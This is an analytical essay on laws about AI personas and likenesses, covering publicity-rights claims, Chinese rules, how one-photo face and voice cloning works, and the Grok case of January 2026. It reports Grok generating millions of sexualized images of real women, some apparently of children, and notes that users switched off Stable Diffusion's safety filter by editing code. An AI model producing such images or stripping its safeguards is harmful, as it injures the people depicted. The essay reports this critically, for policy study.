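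In 2024 Drew Crecente discovered that someone had used the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered in 2006, for a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where users create characters to talk to. The company removed the chatbot after the family complained. Other bereaved people have made chatbots of the dead themselves and found them comforting. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, built one of his dead fiancée from a short description and samples of her messages. Lawmakers would have to decide whose wishes count if a widow wants a persona model of her husband and her children do not.

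There seems to be no well-documented case of someone using a persona to manipulate the person it imitates. A scammer could rehearse a story on a persona of the victim, or an employer could test wage offers on a persona of an employee. The results from the economic games suggest that this would not work very well yet. Park and colleagues mention earlier research in which a model accurately predicted people's later behaviour from records of their everyday computer use, so people with access to such records may get better results. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) notes that Meta has begun recording its employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents, although the stated aim is to automate work, not to predict individual employees.

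### Claims over a name

The NO FAKES Act would not have helped Angwin with Expert Review. It defines a digital replica by a person's voice or visual likeness, and its rule on tools covers only tools for making such replicas. A persona that only writes appears to fall outside both provisions, though one that speaks in a cloned voice could be covered because of the voice.

The bill at least would not affect other claims, because it overrides state law only on voice and visual likeness. Angwin is suing under the right of publicity in California and New York, which also protects a person's name. New York's law requires written consent for commercial use of a living person's name. Under California's common law, she must prove that the company used her identity to its advantage without her consent and that this injured her. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the feature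 used without permission. No court appears to have ruled on her claims yet.

She has some support from *Kellman et al v. Spokeo, Inc* (2022), in which people sued a website for using their names and personal details to advertise its search service. A federal judge in California let the case continue and rejected the company's free-speech defence at that stage, but acknowledged that other judges had disagreed on many of the same issues. Grammarly can also point out that it described its suggestions as "inspired by" the writers. The University of Ottawa's *Online writing tool Grammarly facing lawsuit over AI expert review tool* argues that under Canadian consumer law this wording would matter less than customers' overall impression.

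All of this depends on someone using the name commercially. A man who keeps a persona of his former colleague on his laptop has not used her name commercially. Someone who gives the persona away on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has at least published it, but may earn nothing from it.

### Former employees and the dead

Data protection law is easier to apply to a written persona than to a face model, because anyone who reads the persona can see that it is about a particular person. In Europe, the household exemption may still protect a private individual who keeps one.

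Knowledge that came from a person but no longer describes them is a harder case. Qian and Yu discuss reports that Chinese firms used departed employees' chat histories and documents to train AI workers that continued their jobs. They argue that data protection law and intellectual property law both fit such practical know-how badly. For example, COLLEAGUE.SKILL's document about how a named engineer talks is plainly personal data, but its document about how she reviews code might become an ordinary company checklist once somebody removes her name, even though it still replaces her judgement.

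The GDPR does not protect the dead, so any protection depends on national law. According to DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026), relatives in Spain can generally ask for a dead person's data to be deleted, unless that person had ruled it out. In China, close relatives can sue over harm to a dead person's name or reputation. The Chinese rule could matter in the case of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese adviser on university admissions. Shortly after Zhang's death, someone published "Zhang Xuefeng.skill", which, according to Qian and Yu, uses Zhang's books and interviews to answer questions in Zhang's voice.

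### China's two sets of rules

China's cyberspace regulator proposed rules for "digital humans" in April 2026. Under the draft, providers of these services would need separate consent before using sensitive personal information for modelling, and would have to delete personal information if consent is withdrawn (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*, 2026). This is stronger protection than most Western laws offer. But *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) reports that the draft defines a digital human as a virtual figure that simulates human appearance, so the rules don't seem to cover a persona that only writes.

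Latham & Watkins report that separate rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) explain in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the draft rules covered services that simulate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style for emotional interaction, including by text. That wording would cover a chatbot of a dead husband but probably not a writing tool like Expert Review, because people don't use it for emotional support. The draft applied to companies and others offering services to the public, not to people who keep a persona for themselves.

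Chinese courts had already gone further than either text in one respect. DLA Piper notes that they have treated AI companions with a celebrity's name, likeness and personality traits as a violation of personality rights. This supports a claim against a persona's provider, but the companions used pictures and a name as well as a manner of speaking.

### Biography, parody and criticism

Biographers, impressionists and critics build models of other people, and most do it without permission. A biographer's notes may record how a politician argues, what she fears and which phrases she overuses. A law against possessing such a description would punish people for preparing ordinary books.

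In the United States, this objection is stronger for written personas than for face models, because people read and discuss a page about a politician's habits. The page remains speech even if a chatbot can also use it. Courts protect finished works too. In March 2026, a California appeals court ruled in *Hara v. Netflix* against a drag performer who said a character in a short scene of a comedy series copied her likeness. Fenwick's *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* suggests the decision may also help makers of video games whose characters resemble real people.

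The best reply is that a law can regulate how people use a persona without regulating the description. Angwin objects to a company selling advice under her name, but she isn't trying to stop anyone from writing about her style. American courts have not treated every product that uses a real person as protected expression. Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) describes a case about an app that put users' faces onto pictures of Kyland Young, a reality television contestant. A federal appeals court refused to end the case early because a jury could find that the pictures did not transform Young's likeness enough to be protected.

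A parody chatbot of a prime minister would still be a difficult case, because it talks in the first person and might make money. A court could ask whether users would think the prime minister was involved. That test would distinguish most parodies from the celebrity chatbots on Meta's services.

This reply supports rules about selling, impersonation and harassment, but it does not justify a possession offence. A biographer and a stalker may have identical pages of notes. Proof of criminal intent would distinguish them, and England's fraud law can already cover a persona that someone keeps for use in fraud. Florence's instructions to his chatbots would have been strong evidence of criminal intent, because they contained the professor's address and invited strangers to her home.

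## Making a likeness without a stored personal model

A man who wants a fake picture of his neighbour may not need a face model of her. General AI systems can now copy a face from one photograph, or a voice from a few seconds of speech, on request. This is probably the most serious objection to a possession ban, because the ban would punish people for using one method but not cover an easier one.

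### How a system copies someone it was not trained on

Reference-based generation adds a photograph to the model's input instead of changing the base model's matrices, as a LoRA does. The software turns the photograph into numbers, which the model processes together with the user's request. The model doesn't need further training for each new face, because its developer has already trained it on many pairs of pictures showing the same person or object, so it can carry features from one picture to another.

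Some programs use a face-recognition network to compress the face into a few hundred numbers, much as a speaker embedding describes a voice. Others cut the whole photograph into small patches and give the model all of them. The model's attention layers then work out which patches are useful for each part of the new picture:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q holds a list of d numbers for each patch of the new picture. K holds similar lists for everything the model can use, including the patches of the photograph, and V holds the information it can take from them. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ gives a relevance score for every pair of lists, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When the model draws the neighbour's left eye, the patches of the photograph that show her eyes can get most of the weight.

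Many fakes require no stored model of the person. An undressing tool replaces the clothes in a photograph and leaves the face unchanged. A video model can animate a photograph by using it as the first frame. A common way to imitate a voice is to give a speech model a short recording and its transcript, followed by new text, which the model then speaks in the same voice.

Some of these systems run at home. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen-Image-Edit, an image editor that works this way, in August 2025.

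### What is stored afterwards

When the man closes the program, the numbers describing his neighbour's face normally disappear from the computer's memory. He still has the original photograph, the new picture and perhaps his written request, but no personal model. A possession ban that covered the photograph would also cover family albums.

Online voice services often store a voice profile, which a law could cover. But a customer could avoid the law by using a service that accepts a new upload of the same ten-second clip for each request. This would take slightly longer and produce the same voice.

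A home program might also have a setting that saves the numbers to avoid calculating them again. If the law covered any stored data that can reproduce a face, someone could commit an offence by leaving that setting on. Requiring the holder to know about the file would protect most of these people.

### Where trained models still do better

Researchers usually measure a likeness by giving a real photograph and a generated picture to a face-recognition network, which turns each into a list of numbers. If the lists are a and b, the score is

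similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and usually close to 0 for unrelated faces. Speaker similarity works the same way with speaker embeddings.

These scores are weak evidence that one method has overtaken the other. Each study uses its own people, prompts and recognition network, so scores from different studies can't be compared. A tool could also score nearly 1 by pasting the face from the photograph into every picture, even if it couldn't draw the person laughing or in profile. Ren and colleagues' benchmark, which favoured their own company's trained identity profiles, doesn't settle which method is better either.

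Models trained on a particular person will probably keep some advantages. One photograph taken from the front does not show a person's profile or how their face moves, so a model working from it has to fill in the rest. Twenty photographs leave less to fill in. This matters most in video, where people turn their heads, and in a long series of pictures that all have to show the same person. Most of the fake videos that Cui and colleagues collected from 4chan lasted between five and eight seconds. Someone making a longer video often has to start each clip from the last frame of the one before, and small errors in the face can build up.

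A short recording of someone talking calmly reveals little about how they shout or sing a high note. Companies still ask for much longer recordings for fine-tuned voices than for instant clones. Singing used to be a clear reason to train a model, but Seed-VC, a free voice converter, can now imitate a singer from a clip of up to 30 seconds. It also offers fine-tuning for a closer match.

The 4chan data suggest which method people choose. SDXL, an older image model with many celebrity LoRAs, produced 36.4% of the fully generated images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those showing other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the LoRAs. The choice of video model depended less on the target. Wan, an open model that can animate a single photograph, produced 61.0% of the celebrity videos and 70.7% of the others.

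This evidence is indirect because the researchers used a commercial detector that estimates which base model made a picture but cannot detect whether the user added a LoRA. They also left undressed photographs out of this comparison because the detector often misclassified them as real. Still, the two guides they found on the board fit the pattern. In the guide to making images, users load a LoRA of the target, while in the guide to making videos, they supply a picture.

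A celebrity's face model is convenient because someone else has usually made it already. To make one of a colleague, someone would have to find about 20 clear photographs and train the model, whereas an undressing tool needs one photograph and can cost as little as six cents a picture. A ban on personal models would not cover these tools. It also would not cover about 40% of the sexual models shared on the board, which were for a type of scene or a group of people rather than one person.

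### Grok in January 2026

The clearest example of mass-producing likenesses without personal models involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Without training or downloading anything, X users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok's public account to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

Demand surged after 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They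 estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online abuse, made a higher estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 sexualized images in the sample, or 65%, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample also included 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, from which CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

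Musk had sued the CCDH in 2023, so it was hardly neutral, but the newspaper's separate count supports the CCDH's conclusion that the number was in the millions. A third analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2025), written for AI Forensics, similarly found that 53% of 20,000 Grok images from the week around Christmas contained people wearing very little, most of them women.

Neither total is a count of fake nudes. The CCDH included images of people in underwear or swimwear and did not assess whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Neither method, as Conger and colleagues describe them, separated edited photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualized images an hour, which is lower than the CCDH estimate's average of more than 11,000, so the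 two counts must have used different definitions or covered different posts.

Even if only a tenth of the 3 million images were edits of real people without their consent, Grok would have produced 300,000 of them in 11 days. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with MrDeepFakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a picture. Still, a possession ban would have had no effect on the people using Grok.

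X limited Grok's image generation on the site to some paying customers on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later, it said Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. The account then mostly stopped responding to requests to show people in bikinis, but it still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. These limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make such images in private. In June, an investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

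### How regulators responded

Governments that blocked Grok got the quickest results. PBS's *EU investigates Musk’s AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block it. Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safety measures, and that the Philippines agreed to restore it after the developer promised to remove image-manipulation tools. In the United States, California's attorney general sent xAI a letter on 16 January demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images. Quartz reports that more than 30 state attorneys general also criticized the company.

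Formal investigations took much longer. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that the Grok deepfakes violated the country's privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). This is a useful precedent for people whose photographs a company alters, because the commissioner did not need to find a stored model of anyone.

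In Britain, Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three weeks later it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in that investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Katten's *Ofcom’s Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act covers AI pictures that users share on a social network but leaves out some chatbots that interact with only one user at a time. The case therefore concerns X, where the pictures were public.

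In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that, nine months after opening the case, the regulator was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional finding. Britain's offence of creating an intimate image of an adult without consent came into force only on 6 February, so it did not apply to what users did in January.

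The European Commission's investigation is also unresolved. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images on X as low risk. Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and asks whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce its existing ones.

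The EU's ban on nudification systems took effect on 2 December. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible there a day later. One day is too short to judge the ban, but a deadline alone clearly won't close those sites.

### How much use would a possession ban prevent?

People could weaken a ban by switching to other ways of making likenesses. Suppose 100 people download personal models from public websites, and each makes the same number of pictures. After a country bans possession and the websites remove the models, 20 people stop, 40 train their own models, 30 switch to reference-based tools and 10 get models from archives. If everyone who continues makes as many pictures as before, the total number of pictures falls by only 20%.

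The websites' own statistics would look far better than this because downloads would fall to zero, but those figures would leave out what the other 80 people were doing.

These numbers are invented, and small changes to them alter the answer a great deal.

| Change to the example | Pictures left, if there were 100 before | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 + 30 + 10 = 80 | Down 20% |
| Half of those who would train their own find it too hard or too risky, and stop | 20 + 30 + 10 = 60 | Down 40% |
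| Online services turn away 20 of the 30 who switch, and those 20 stop | 40 + 10 + 10 = 60 | Down 40% |
| People who switch make twice as many pictures because it is quicker | 40 + 60 + 10 = 110 | Up 10% |
| The busiest 20 people make 56% of the pictures, and none of them stops | 100 − (20 × 0.55) = 89 | Down 11% |

The 56% in the last row comes from Ghosh and colleagues' study of Civitai, where the most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the deepfake bounties. The other 80 people would make 44 pictures in total, or 0.55 each, so if 20 of them stopped, there would be 11 fewer pictures. Requests are not the same as pictures, but it is reasonable to expect the least committed users to stop first.

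The second row depends on enforcement. People who train their own models would still be breaking the law, but the police would rarely know. Switching to a reference-based tool would avoid the possession offence, so the ban gives people a reason to switch.

The example also starts with people who download ready-made models, most of which depict celebrities. Many people who want a fake picture of a classmate would use a single photograph even without a ban. The reduction could therefore be much smaller than 20% for victims who are not famous.

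To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need to follow the same users before and after a ban and record how many pictures they made and with which tools. An anonymous survey could estimate how many stopped, although people might not admit to a crime. A regulator with powers to demand information could ask companies for logs that could show whether requests to alter photographs of real people rose at the same time. Comparing the results with those from a similar country without a ban would help to separate the ban's effect from that of new technology. The studies made after Civitai's ban cannot supply these figures because they counted links and posts rather than pictures per person.

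### What other rules can reach

Safeguards on general services, bans on supplying tools and offences covering the finished pictures each deal with part of the problem.

| How someone makes the likeness | Safeguards on online services | Supply ban | Output offence | Possession ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An online service edits a photograph | Can block the request | Covers the service if the law treats it as an unlawful tool | Covers the picture | No |
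| An open model edits a photograph at home | No | Covers suppliers of specialized tools, but usually not of general editors | Covers the picture, if anyone finds it | No |
| A face model downloaded from a public site | No | Covers the uploader and sometimes the site | Covers the picture | Yes |
| A face model trained and kept at home | No | No | Covers the picture, if anyone finds it | Yes, if the police find the model |

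Only an output offence covers all four methods, because it doesn't depend on how someone made the picture. However, it applies only once the picture exists. Most output offences also cover only sexual images, so they would not help a woman whose neighbour fakes a video of her shouting racist abuse.

Safeguards on services can stop a picture from being made. For DALL-E 2, released in 2022, OpenAI filtered the training data, users' requests and the finished pictures. Researchers sometimes got around the filters, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 to make sexual fakes of particular people on a large scale. Grok was an exception among the big commercial systems, according to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet in Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws*. She adds that if Grok behaved like its competitors, people could still make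 these images, but less easily.

The law could give companies more reason to build safeguards. Tushnet describes options ranging from holding only the user responsible to making the toolmaker pay for every misuse, however careful it had been. Arkansas chose a middle option in 2025. Its attorney general can sue the provider or developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake, but only if the company had no reasonable safeguards against such use.

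Open models that people run at home are the hardest case. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users could turn it off by editing a line of code. Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by changing the model itself, for example by keeping sexual images out of its training data or training it to "unlearn" how to make them. Kamachee and colleagues cite one method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images. Alibaba said it had filtered the training data for Wan, but people still use it to make sexual videos, so a developer's statement that it filtered the data is not enough.

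None of these measures work on models people have already downloaded. They also do little to stop non-sexual fakes, because an image editor that can put a man in a new suit for his job application can also put him at a rally he never attended.

### Whether partial obstacles are worth it

A rule can be worthwhile even if most people find a way around it. Kamachee and colleagues compare sexual deepfakes with pirated films. They cite research that found that legal sales rose 11–14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies, although anyone determined could still find them. They think small obstacles may work particularly well against deepfakes because many of their makers are teenagers with little technical skill.

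The Grok case supports both this argument and the objection to a possession ban. People could already make fake nudes with other tools in December 2025, but the number of images jumped fourteenfold when Musk drew attention to a free tool inside an app they already used. The number fell again when X restricted the tool to paying customers. So convenience affects how many pictures people make, and some users turned away from an easy service will not bother with a harder one.

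The burden a rule is allowed to impose should depend on how much it hinders misuse. Requiring Grok to refuse to undress people affects millions of users, and an innocent user loses very little. Removing a face model from a public site inconveniences everyone who would have downloaded it, and prevents some lawful satire and fan art. A possession offence mainly deters people who fear that the police will search their computers. To enforce it, the police have to examine private devices and work out what the files are for. Anyone with one photograph and an image editor can still make the same picture without having an illegal file.
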